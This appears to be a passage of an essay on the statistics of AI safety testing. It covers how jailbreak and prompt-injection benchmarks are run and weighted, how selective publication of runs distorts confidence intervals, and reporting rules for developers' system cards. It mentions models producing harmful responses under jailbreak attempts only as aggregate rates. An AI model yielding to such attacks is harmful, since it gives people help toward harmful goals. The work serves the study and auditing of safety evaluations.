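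Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced the second, newer tracker in *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026). Its Safety Index covers 56 models and combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which uses common jailbreak techniques. The index rewards both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, since a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, which reduces disputes about what counts as harmful.

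A score that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones depends on how the two are weighted. Suppose one model refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while a second refuses 92% and answers 95%. If refusals carry two thirds of the weight, the second model scores higher, 93.0 to 92.0. If they carry three quarters, the first scores higher, 93.5 to 92.8. Artificial Analysis gives refusals the greater weight, which is reasonable for serious harms, but a confidence interval around the final score would not include uncertainty about the weights.

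The index also tests closed and open-weight models under different conditions. Artificial Analysis reaches closed models through their developers' services, and runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers. An attacker would face the same conditions, because anyone can download an open-weight model and leave the classifiers off. But a gap between a closed and an open-weight model reflects the developer's service as well as the models' training.

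Neither Gray Swan nor Artificial Analysis is fully independent of the other or of AI developers. Gray Swan runs tests that OpenAI and Anthropic report in their system cards, and according to Anthropic it built the prompt-injection benchmark with government institutes and model developers. Its list of updates for December 2026 includes results for an NVIDIA model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", apparently a version with Gray Swan's own protection. Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a classification of risks that it developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both make AI models, and with support from Gray Swan and about two dozen others. These ties don't show that any result is wrong.

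### When a developer and an outsider disagree

A developer's failure rate can differ from an outside tester's without selective publication, and the developer's rate is sometimes the higher one. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra failed on 8.5% of requests, while Gray Swan reported rates of 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The two organisations tested different releases and different kinds of harm, and OpenAI chose attacks that were meant to be hard.

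OpenAI and Anthropic run many of their harm tests on the model alone, while the public service that outsiders test also includes safeguard classifiers. An outsider may therefore record a lower rate even with the same prompts, though a skilled attacker who makes more attempts could record a higher one. Differences in definitions alone can change a rate by tens of percentage points, as the experiments with judges and attempt budgets showed.

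Models can be tested under different conditions on the same outside benchmark. For Gray Swan's prompt-injection test, Anthropic had its blocking classifiers on, with the usual fallback to Claude Opus 4.8, but left off its special defences against prompt injection. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tests other companies' models through their public services, with whatever protections those include. A difference between Claude and GPT on this benchmark therefore reflects the safeguards in place as well as the models themselves.

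A reviewer can treat a gap between two results as a sign of selective publication only if both come from tests with the same model version, prompts, safeguards, attempt limit and judge. Public records rarely contain such pairs.

### A survey of about 100,000 results

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered 101,955 published results for 5,816 models and converted them to a common format. The results came from 635 benchmarks covering all kinds of AI tests, from mathematics to safety. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result.

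About 900 combinations had results from more than one party, and in 7.2% of these the scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold. In a narrower group of 181 comparisons between organisations on the same metric, 94 (52%) exceeded the threshold. The researchers used the same threshold for every test and didn't allow for sampling error. If two testers each draw 200 questions at random for a model that answers 80% correctly, their scores will differ by more than five percentage points about a fifth of the time. Some of the 94 disagreements are therefore probably due to chance, and others come from different test settings.

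Missing details usually prevent a reader from finding the cause. Reuel and colleagues checked whether results came with the few settings needed to repeat a test, such as how random the model's answers are and how long they can be. At least one setting was missing from 96.5% of results. For 180 combinations that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none.

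Developers were the only source for 0.8% of the reporting on safety benchmarks, compared with 12.5% for general benchmarks and 15.1% for agentic benchmarks, which test models on multi-step tasks. This counts against the idea that the public record on safety is mainly developers grading themselves.

However, the survey draws mostly on shared testing software, public leaderboards and contributions from researchers. Outsiders can run the benchmarks in those sources, but not OpenAI's difficult prompts from real use or Anthropic's tests in 16 policy areas, because the companies keep those prompts private. The 0.8% therefore doesn't mean that outsiders have checked nearly all the safety figures in system cards.

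The survey's format also has a field for a link to a preregistration, a public plan that a tester files before seeing any results. Such a plan would let readers check whether a developer chose the analysis in advance. The field was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

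## What readers can infer about unpublished results

A safety reviewer usually has one favourable result and doesn't know how many hidden runs there were, meaning evaluations that the developer ran and could have published but didn't. The reviewer can still calculate how many hidden runs there would have to be for the result to no longer support the developer's claim.

### How many hidden runs would undo a claim

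Suppose a developer reports 3 successful jailbreaks in 200 attempts and claims that the true rate is below 5%. Let q be the probability of a count that low in one run if the true rate were exactly 5%. The binomial model puts q at 0.9%. If the developer made m runs in all, including the published one, the chance that at least one of them had 3 successes or fewer is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

The claim remains significant at the 5% level as long as this chance is at most 5%. The chance is 4.4% with one published run and four hidden ones, but a fifth hidden run raises it to 5.3%, which is above the limit.

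| Successes in 200 attempts | q | Most runs the claim survives, including the published one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.2% | None |
| 4 | 2.6% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.90% | 5 |
| 2 | 0.23% | 21 |
| 1 | 0.040% | 126 |
| 0 | 0.0035% | 1,463 |

A developer who reports 4 successes in 200 jailbreak attempts can claim with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 5%, but a single unpublished run of the same size is enough to undo that claim. If the developer reports no successes in 200, undoing the claim would take nearly 300,000 unpublished attempts, so a reviewer can stop worrying about lucky runs and ask about the prompts and the judge instead.

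Going over one of these limits means only that luck would produce such a result too often for the reviewer to rule luck out. It doesn't show that the true rate is 5% or more, and the limits don't estimate how many hidden runs exist.

Larger runs make the developer's claim of a rate below 5% much more robust to selective publication. A measured rate of 2% from 4 successes in 200 supports the claim only if there was just one run. The same rate from 8 in 400 supports it even if the developer picked the lowest of 29 runs, and from 20 in 1,000, the lowest of about 67,000. Larger runs didn't improve the coverage of a selected interval, because the interval's ends move closer to the estimate as the run grows. The 5% in the claim stays fixed, and a large run rarely produces an estimate of 2% by luck when the true rate is 5%.

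The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, share one true rate and use one definition of success. The first two assumptions can be relaxed. If the runs are not independent, the reviewer can require m × q to be at most 0.05, which lowers the last two limits in the table to 123 and 1,426 and leaves the others unchanged. If the developer tested several versions of the model, the limits still hold for a claim about the published version, because any version with a true rate of 5% or more has a probability of at most q of scoring so low.

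Correlation between attempts within a run weakens the inference far more. With 20 prompts, 10 tries at each and the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, a beta-binomial model with a true rate of 5% gives a 1.2% chance that all 200 attempts fail. A published result of zero therefore rules out a 5% rate at the 95% confidence level only if it was selected from at most 4 runs, compared with 1,463 if the attempts were independent.

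Readers can't correct for a failure of the third assumption. If a developer publishes a low rate for one attempt and withholds a high rate for a hundred attempts, the low rate isn't due to luck, so knowing the number of runs wouldn't help.

### Rosenthal's fail-safe number

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they combined published studies. In *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (1979), Robert Rosenthal described an extreme case in which journals print the 5% of studies that find an effect by chance, while the other 95% stay in researchers' file drawers. He proposed calculating how many unpublished studies would cancel the published finding.

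The method gives each of k published studies a score Z, the number of standard errors between its result and no effect. The combined score is the sum of the Zs divided by √k. Adding N hidden studies that average zero leaves the sum alone and changes the divisor to √(N + k). Setting the result equal to 1.645, the one-sided 5% threshold, gives

N = (sum of Z)² / 2.706 − k

Rosenthal suggested that publication bias was unlikely to matter if N exceeded 5k + 10. Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos (2014), in *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, cite reviews in which 22% of combined analyses in psychology and 30% in ecology used his method.

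Rosenthal's formula makes a basic error by assuming that the unpublished studies average zero. *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference* (Scargle, 1999) shows this with an example in which 1,000 studies test an effect that doesn't exist and journals publish the 50 with the highest scores. Those 50 average 2.06, and the other 950 average −0.11 because the highest scores have been removed. The formula implies that about 3,900 hidden studies would be needed to cancel the finding, when 950 were enough to create it. The rule of thumb requires only 260, so this false effect passes easily.

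The most famous use of the number has the same fault. Rosenthal and Donald Rubin calculated that 65,122 hidden studies would be needed to cancel 345 published studies on how one person's expectations affect another's behaviour, and they thought it unlikely that so many existed. In 1980 Richard Darlington pointed out that if only the 5% of studies that reached significance by chance were published, 345 publications would require 6,900 studies in total. Schonemann and Scargle (2008), in *A Generalized Publication Bias Model*, report that the journal rejected Darlington's paper, as well as a similar one by Hoben Thomas after nearly five years of review. Satish Iyengar and Joel Greenhouse finally published this criticism in 1988.

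For a single AI test, Rosenthal's formula instead gives too few hidden runs. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 successes in 200, it gives about 1, 2, 3 and 5, while the hidden-run calculation above gives 4, 20, 125 and 1,462. Rosenthal's method pools the published run with ordinary ones, and a few ordinary runs are enough to dilute one good result. The hidden-run calculation treats the other runs as unpublished and finds how often the best run would look this good, which is what a reviewer of selected results needs to know. In Scargle's example, there are 19 hidden studies for each published one, however many are published. Rosenthal's ratio rises with the number published, so it is too low for up to 12 published studies and too high for 13 or more.

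Both methods test whether a claim holds, but neither estimates the true value with the missing results included. Fragkos and colleagues make the same criticism of the fail-safe number. A reviewer might learn that a rate would stay "below 5%" even if 20 unpublished runs were included, and still not know whether it is 1% or 4%.

### Should silence count against the developer?

The reviewer has so far treated the developer's silence as uninformative, but two economists argued in 1981 that a sensible reader should treat such silence as bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but can't lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six", buyers should conclude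 that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If a box has no label, they should assume that it is empty. A seller who expects this reasoning does best to print the exact number.

Suppose developers' true jailbreak rates are spread evenly between 0% and 10%, and every developer knows its own. If readers assume that developers that don't publish average 5%, every developer below 5% gains by publishing. The rest then average 7.5%, so those between 5% and 7.5% publish too, and the average of those remaining rises to 8.75%. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer at 10% has nothing to gain by publishing.

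Milgrom (1981) proved a general version of this result in *Good News and Bad News*. A seller can always disclose everything, so a seller who withholds information must do at least as well as under full disclosure. But buyers with correct expectations are right on average, so sellers as a group can't gain by withholding information. Since no seller loses, a gain for one would be a gain for the group, so no seller gains by hiding anything that matters.

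Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k of the seller's N pieces of data. The seller shows the k best, and the buyer assumes that each missing piece is no better than the worst one shown. A developer who publishes the best of m runs to readers who know m is in the same position as the seller. But the number of runs behind a system card varies, and readers can't verify it. Milgrom noted that the model would change if N varied and the buyer couldn't verify it, but did not work out that case.

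In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) studied why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), Dye argued that some senders have no evidence, so a sender with bad evidence can pretend to be one of them.

The example with rates from 0% to 10% shows how much this matters. Let t be the probability, in readers' eyes, that a developer has run the test. A developer with no result has to stay silent, and such developers average 5%. One with a result stays silent if its own rate is higher than the rate readers attach to silence. The cut-off where the two are equal is

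10% × (1 − √(1 − t)) / t

If t is 50%, developers with rates above 5.9% hide them. At 90% the cut-off is 7.6%, and even at 99% it is only 9.1%. Even readers who are nearly certain that a test took place therefore underestimate the worst developers' rates. In a later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye found that firms disclose more when investors are more likely to learn whether the firm has any information to disclose.

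This helps explain why system cards report regressions on established tests, where readers would notice a missing row, but not how many times each test was run. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* describes a similar case, in which an investment fund hides poor early returns by pretending that its trading record is shorter than it is. Sceptical readers can therefore push developers to disclose whole tests much more easily than extra runs of the same test.

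Unravelling can also fail when readers know that the evidence exists. One reason is that disclosure can have downsides for the sender. In the models that *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) reviews, a sender withholds any result that isn't good enough to outweigh them. The downsides needn't be financial. For example, a developer may worry that a detailed result would help attackers, and readers can't easily tell whether it withheld the result for that reason or out of embarrassment.

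Developers may also withhold exact rates when readers have only a few possible decisions, because a small improvement in a reader's opinion may then gain a developer nothing. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines this case. Suppose a reviewer approves any model whose expected rate is 4% or less, and true rates are spread evenly from 0% to 10%. Every developer below 8% can truthfully announce "our rate is below 8%". That group averages 4%, so the reviewer approves all of them, including models with nearly twice the permitted rate. The safest developers have no reason to say more, because they are approved anyway. A reviewer can prevent this by judging each developer on the worst rate its statement allows instead of the average.

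### How sceptical people really are

The theory also depends on readers assuming that withheld results are unfavourable. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where one player holds private information and chooses whether to show it to another. The senders had information to disclose, so the theory predicted that they would disclose nearly all of it. Instead, they showed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information.

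It was reasonable for senders to withhold information, because many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback.

A laboratory game with simple payoffs is very different from a safety review, and professional reviewers may be more suspicious than the people in this experiment. But to correct their mistakes, reviewers would have to learn repeatedly what the unpublished results were, and they rarely do because those results normally stay hidden.

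### When a selected result tells you more

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic sample selection*, found that the highest values selected from a large sample can be more useful to someone making a decision than the same number of values drawn at random.

Normal noise is one case where selection helps. The lowest of ten independent estimates falls on average 1.54 standard errors below the true rate, but it also varies less than a single estimate does, with a standard deviation of 0.59 standard errors instead of 1. A reader who knows that the developer made ten runs can add 1.54 standard errors to the published figure. The corrected estimate is then about as precise as the average of three ordinary runs. (Publishing all ten would of course be better still.)

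In general, whether selecting the highest values helps or harms the decision maker depends on the reverse hazard rate, which is the probability density at a value divided by the probability of falling at or below it. Selection always helps if this function is log-supermodular, which roughly means that raising the quantity being estimated increases the function by a larger factor at high values than at low ones. It always harms if the function has the reverse pattern, called log-submodular. In a 2017 version of their paper, Di Tillio and colleagues found that selection can also do harm when the distribution has thick tails, because extreme values are then common and the best of many draws may be an outlier. Jailbreak counts follow a normal distribution only roughly.

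The reader also has to know that selection happened and how much. Suppose a reviewer thinks one run and ten runs are equally likely, and adds the average correction of 0.77 standard errors. Not knowing the number of runs then raises the typical error to 1.12 standard errors, which is worse than for a single unselected run. In 2018, Di Tillio and colleagues extended their analysis to uncertain and unanticipated selection, which reviewers of system cards normally face. The result is a good argument for disclosing the number of runs, but it is no reason to trust a figure published without that number.

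### Antidepressant trials, where the complete file exists

In medicine, researchers have been able to examine some unpublished results directly instead of inferring them. Drug companies seeking US approval must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to rely on, state their methods in advance, and submit the results. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for the matching journal articles.

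| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive, while the journals reported 48 of 51 (94%) as positive. Turner and colleagues gave 95% binomial intervals of 39% to 63% for the FDA's share and 84% to 99% for the journals' share; these intervals do not overlap. Someone who read every article and computed the interval correctly would still have missed the true share by more than 30 percentage points.

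Missing trials account for only about half of that gap. Of the 51 published trials, the FDA considered 37 positive, or 73%. Leaving trials out raised the share from 51% to 73%, and presenting failed or unclear trials as successes raised it to 94%. In the 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's conclusions, the main result the company had specified in advance wasn't statistically significant. Two articles gave it less prominence than a better result, and nine left it out. The equivalent in a jailbreak test is changing the definition of success after seeing the counts, which the hidden-run calculation can't detect.

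Selection also inflated the apparent benefit of the drugs. Turner and colleagues measured this benefit as the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. In the FDA's data, the published trials averaged 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15.

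All 12 drugs still beat placebo when the researchers combined every trial, so selection had exaggerated a real effect. The researchers couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or editors had rejected them. They also counted trials as unpublished if they appeared only in articles covering several trials, which probably overstates how many were hidden. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* that the inflation had fallen from 0.10 to 0.05 for four newer drugs.

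### What carries over to AI tests

As with the antidepressant data, a confidence interval on a jailbreak rate can be correct for the published results and far from the truth, and unreported tests and altered definitions can distort the rate by similar amounts. But nothing in the antidepressant data suggests that jailbreak rates are wrong by a third, and system cards report bad results more openly than these journals did.

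Nobody can yet repeat Turner's comparison for AI, because no regulator has a complete record of a developer's safety tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on safety testing, warns against treating either developers' safety reports or academic attack papers as an unbiased census. It also notes that failed attacks and failed attempts to reproduce results may go unpublished, so the missing results don't all support the same conclusion.

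AI tests are also much easier to repeat than drug trials. The antidepressant file held about six trials per drug, averaging 170 patients each, and a company could hardly have run another twenty unnoticed. A developer can send 200 prompts to a model automatically and do it again after every change. A limit of 5 or even 21 runs, which would be reassuring for a drug trial, is therefore weak protection for a jailbreak rate.

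Responsibility for a missing result is easier to assign in a system card than in a journal article, because the developer both writes and publishes the card. Outside testers could fill some gaps if they were free to publish. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of 12 developers' safety policies, found that none had committed to letting external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

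The ease of running these tests also helps the reviewer. Repeating an antidepressant trial means recruiting new patients, while a reviewer with access to a public model can make 200 fresh attempts and know that m is 1. The reviewer still can't reproduce a test if the developer keeps the prompts private. *EvalSafetyGap* adds that a model's weights, system prompt or filters may change while the product name stays the same, so the reviewer may not be testing the same system the developer tested.

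## Reporting rules that would make an interval credible

A reviewer who can't repeat a developer's private test has to rely on what the developer reports about it. Eight reporting rules would each remove a fault that can make a published interval misleading. The rules depend on separating confirmatory evaluations from exploratory ones. In a confirmatory evaluation, the developer fixes the model, data, scoring and analysis before seeing any results. Exploratory evaluations include the routine checks that engineers run while building a model.

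Suppose a system card reports only "2% jailbreak rate (95% interval 0.8% to 5.0%)". This is the Wilson interval for 4 successes in 200 attempts, here one attempt per prompt. All further figures about this model are invented to show how each rule changes the interval or its meaning.

### Naming the test in advance

Before testing the final model, the developer files a dated plan. It names the claim, the model version, the safeguards, the source and number of prompts, the attempt budget, the judge and the formula for the interval. Without the plan, the developer could choose a convenient definition after seeing the counts, as happened in the antidepressant trials whose authors dropped or played down their main result.

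The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends this practice, which it calls preregistration. The network, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, wrote the document for outside testers. The recommended version is demanding, requiring testers to write and approve the experiments and a draft report of the results before they start setting up the model.

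The main drawback of a plan is the staff time it takes shortly before a launch. A plan might also reveal sensitive details, but the developer can keep the text private and publish a cryptographic hash of it, as Reuel and colleagues suggest. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any edit to the file changes the code. When the developer later releases the plan, readers can use the hash to check that it is the original.

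A dishonest developer could file ten hashed plans and release only the one that suits the results, so the public register has to show how many plans each developer filed. A developer could also specify an easy test, but readers could see that from the plan.

The 200-attempt run in the example wasn't in any plan, so the developer has to label it exploratory. The interval is still 0.8% to 5.0%, but it describes only the chance variation in one run. Readers can't assume that intervals published this way contain the true rate 95% of the time.

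### Counting every run

To deal with hidden runs, the developer reports how many eligible runs it made, which version each tested and what each found. An eligible run is any run that could have supplied the published figure, so a test of an unrelated harm doesn't count.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already tells testers to tag each log as a debugging, development or final run. It also asks them to record which settings they tried and discarded, and why they chose the final ones. A developer that keeps these records can count its runs and discarded settings with little extra work.

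Developers may run thousands of routine tests, many automatically after each change to a model, but few are eligible for any one claim, and software can count those that are. A high count does no harm if the published figure comes from a later confirmatory test on new data. Readers then mainly need to know that the developer ran the confirmatory test only once.

The obvious ways to cheat are to relabel a bad run as debugging, or to stop it early and leave it out. Tagging each run as debugging or not before its results are visible prevents the relabeling, and counting unfinished runs prevents the omission.

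In the example, the log lists five candidate versions that the developer tested on the same 200 prompts, with 4, 6, 9, 11 and 13 successes. The developer released the version with 4. The Bonferroni correction for five versions replaces the 95% interval with a 99% one, which runs from 0.6% to 6.5%.

The correction widens the interval but leaves the estimate at 2%, which is probably too low because of the winner's curse. The five versions average 4.3%. If their errors were independent, only about 38% of the variance between them would reflect real differences under the normal model used earlier, which would put the released version's true rate near 3.4%.

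### A fresh test of the released version

Retesting the chosen version on new prompts removes the winner's curse and any advantage the model gained from tuning against the old prompts. The developer has to report where the new prompts came from, whether anyone had used them before, and whether the tested version is the one released to the public.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers the last point in its reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. The standard requires a developer that tested only an earlier or alternative version of a model to estimate how that version's abilities differ from those of the deployed one.

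As a starting point, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using two to five test questions for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final test. This split works for measuring what a model can do, because testers need many questions to find the best way of prompting it, but it leaves too few for measuring rare failures. Out of 200 jailbreak prompts, only 40 to 60 would remain for the final test, and zero successes in 50 attempts is still consistent with a true rate as high as 7.1%. A developer that wants to show a low rate should save most of its prompts for the final test.

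An outside body can also hold the new data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has launched a programme that keeps models from seeing test data in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme starts with models that handle both images and text.

None of the eight rules requires a developer to publish its prompts. New prompts cost money, and developers reasonably worry that later models might train on published ones, which would spoil them as a test. A developer can instead publish results under code numbers, show the prompts to an outside reviewer, and release them when it retires the test. Until then, readers can't judge how hard the prompts are. As a partial remedy, McCaslin and colleagues ask for at least one example question and answer, redacted if necessary, and a statement of whether it is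 typical.

A developer could still pass off lightly reworded old prompts as new ones, or change the model after the test. Having different people write the new prompts reduces the first risk. If the model changes after the test, the developer should test it again, or at least state clearly that the result is for an earlier version.

In the example, the developer makes five attempts at each of 400 new prompts, and an automatic judge flags 70 of the 2,000 responses as harmful. The rate is 3.5%, with an ordinary Wilson interval of 2.8% to 4.4%. Selection among the five versions no longer biases the result, but the interval is too narrow because it is calculated as if the 2,000 attempts were independent and the judge made no errors.

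### Publishing every confirmatory result

The developer lists every test named in the plan beside its result, including tests the model failed and tests nobody finished. Readers then know that the developer didn't publish the 3.5% merely because it fell below some threshold.

Requiring a company to publish whatever it finds costs little money but may badly damage its reputation, so the company may prefer not to look for weaknesses. Separating exploratory tests from those whose results must be published helps, because engineers can still search for weaknesses without publishing each one, as long as they count the runs.

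The separation doesn't fully answer the objection. A developer could keep labeling its hardest tests exploratory and include in its plan only those it expects to pass. Requiring every plan to cover a fixed list of harms would limit this, though developers would probably spend time on tests that tell readers little about their model.

Some results could also help attackers, for example by showing which kinds of request succeed most often. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement in its report. This makes sense for prompts and methods, but an overall success count rarely needs the same protection. If a weakness hasn't been fixed, the developer can say that a result exists and give the date it will publish the figure.

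The exemption can become too broad. In one of their sample answers, an invented company cites internal tests of 12 threat scenarios as important evidence that its model doesn't need a higher risk rating. The company gives no figures because the details are hazardous, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the results.

A developer might also abandon a test that is going badly, so the plan should fix the number of attempts in advance and require the developer to report partial counts from any test that stops early.

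The example's plan names five confirmatory tests, of which the jailbreak test is one, and the developer publishes all five results.

### Counts by prompt and by attempt

A total of 70 in 2,000 doesn't show whether a few prompts worked repeatedly or many worked once. The developer can settle this with six numbers:

| Flagged attempts out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
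| Number of prompts | 368 | 14 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

This takes almost no effort and reveals no prompt text. It also lets readers calculate rates other than the developer's headline rate. Of the 400 prompts, 32 (8.0%) had at least one flagged response, with a Wilson interval of 5.7% to 11.1%. For someone worried about a persistent attacker, 8.0% is closer to the relevant rate than 3.5%.

A developer could distort these counts by discarding prompts as faulty after seeing the responses, so it should list every exclusion and the reason for it. It should also report how many prompts come from each template, because it could make 400 prompts by rewording 40, and the total alone would hide the correlation between them.

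### Allowing for repeated attempts and judge errors

A reader can use the count table to correct for repeated attempts at the same prompt. Averaging the five attempts at each prompt gives 400 averages, and their spread gives a standard error of 0.70 percentage points. Treating the 2,000 attempts as independent would give 0.41. The design effect is the square of the ratio of these two standard errors, or about 2.9, so the 2,000 attempts are as informative as about 680 independent ones. With this correction, the Wilson interval widens to 2.4% to 5.2%.

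To measure the judge's errors, people label 1,060 responses that the same version gave to a separate set of harder prompts. The judge caught 48 of the 60 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 harmless ones. The corrected rate is

(3.5% − 0.5%) / (80% − 0.5%) = 3.8%

Adding the uncertainty in the judge's two error rates, using the earlier formula, lowers the effective sample size to about 400. The interval becomes 2.3% to 6.1%. This assumes the judge makes errors equally often on the harder prompts, which the developer chose because harmful responses are rare on ordinary ones.

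The judge's errors also affect the 8.0% figure. With a false positive rate of 0.5% and independent errors, the judge would flag at least one of five harmless responses for about 2.5% of prompts. Up to 10 of the 32 flagged prompts could therefore be false alarms.

Labelling is the main expense here. A developer could cheat mainly by calibrating the judge on responses it handles well, or by trying several formulas and publishing the narrowest interval. If the plan names the formula and the calibration set, and the developer publishes the counts, a reader can redo the calculation.

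The developer also has to say whether the interval is for the rate on its own 400 prompts or the rate across the attacks users might send, which is what matters for deployment. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its February 2026 publication AI 800-3, draws the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". When NIST compared 22 language models on three benchmarks, some pairs appeared to differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

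NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together, and separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Two sets of reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies, both had average scores near 83%. The language models answered each table question more consistently, but their scores varied more between table questions. Repeating a question therefore adds less information for the table task, and the same is true of repeating a jailbreak prompt when a few prompts account for most successes.

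On NIST's data, mixed models gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but they need more assumptions. In the jailbreak example, only 32 of the 400 prompts had any flagged responses, so there would be little data for checking a mixed model's assumptions about prompt difficulty.

### Claims about several tests

A developer with five confirmatory tests may want to say that all five true rates lie within their intervals. With independent tests and ordinary 95% intervals, the chance that at least one interval misses its true rate is 23%. A Bonferroni correction uses a 99% interval for each test, which widens the jailbreak interval to between 2.0% and 7.1%. The developer has to disclose how many tests it counted, because otherwise it could split one large set between two documents and correct for each half separately.

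A reader who cares only about jailbreaks, and would have read that result whatever it was, can use the uncorrected interval. The correction is for readers who pick out the best of the five results or rely on all five at once.

Because a stricter threshold makes it harder to call any change significant, a company could also use this rule to dismiss a real rise in harmful responses as chance. The correction should therefore apply to claims that a model is safe or has improved. For warnings that it has become worse, the developer can keep a looser threshold, as OpenAI did for harm rates on simulated traffic, and report the uncorrected results.

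### Keeping an old test for one more release

When a developer replaces a test, it should run the old test once more, on the new model, and publish both results side by side so that readers can distinguish changes in the model from the effect of changing the test.

Rerunning a standard set of prompts on a new model is usually inexpensive. If a test relied on a discontinued service or a faulty tool, the developer may no longer be able to run it and should say so. The developer could also keep a test that every model passes and retire an informative one early, so its plan should list the tests it will retire before it has the new model's results.

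In the example, the test due for retirement has 300 prompts, each tried once. The judge flagged 12 responses from the new model and 9 from the previous one. If the two samples were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The result isn't evidence that the model has become worse or that it has improved.

### The full statement

With all eight rules applied, the developer would replace the bare claim with something like this invented statement:

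> This test measures how often a single attempt gets usable help with a harmful goal from the released version, with outer safeguards switched off. The test is one of five confirmatory tests, all reported in this card, and the developer filed its plan before it began. The developer made five attempts at each of 400 new prompts, and an automatic judge flagged 70 of the 2,000 responses, from 32 different prompts. In a separate sample that people labelled, the judge caught 48 of 60 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 5 of 1,000 harmless ones. After correction for the judge's errors, the estimated success rate is 3.8% of attempts (95% interval 2.3% to 6.1%). The interval is for new prompts from the same source and allows for repeated attempts and judge errors. For claims about all five tests together, the interval is 2.0% to 7.1%. The developer had earlier tested five candidate versions, with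 4, 6, 9, 11 and 13 successes in 200 attempts each, and released the one with 4. On the test that this one replaces, the judge flagged 12 of 300 responses, compared with 9 of 300 for the previous model.

The estimate has nearly doubled, and a reader can no longer take 5% as the upper limit. Most of the increase comes from the fresh test. The interval is wider mainly because of the rules on clustering and judge errors, without which it would have ended at 4.4%.

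### What existing proposals require

Several groups have proposed standards for reporting AI tests, and two of the standards have names that are easy to confuse. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) presents a short summary sheet for a model's results. Evaluation Cards, the database by Reuel and colleagues described earlier, has its own schema, or list of fields to fill in.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a third proposal, the January 2026 draft of AI 800-2. The draft gives voluntary guidance on choosing and running benchmarks and on analysing and reporting the results. The table compares the proposals' requirements on three points, using NIST's summaries of its two publications.

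| Proposal | Uncertainty | Sample size | Unpublished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | An interval, standard error or similar measure | Number of questions, and number of runs behind the published figure | No count required |
| EvalCards (Dhar and colleagues) | No field in the template | No field in the template | No field in the template |
| Evaluation Cards (Reuel and colleagues) | Optional fields | Optional field | A question in the guidance, but no field in the schema |
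| AI 800-2 draft and AI 800-3 (NIST) | Methods for calculating intervals, and a clear statement of what they estimate | No minimum mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Best practice (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) | A standard error or interval | A calculation of how many questions the test needs, where possible | Records of discarded settings, but no duty to publish them |

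STREAM has the most detailed requirements, with 28 criteria. Its developers consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets in full and half a point for each it meets in part.

A developer can get full marks on STREAM's relevant criteria and still publish a selected result. STREAM asks only for the number of runs "included for the statistics reported", so a developer that made ten runs and published the best can truthfully answer "one". It also asks whether the developer registered in advance how it would interpret the results, but an honest "no" satisfies that part of the criterion.

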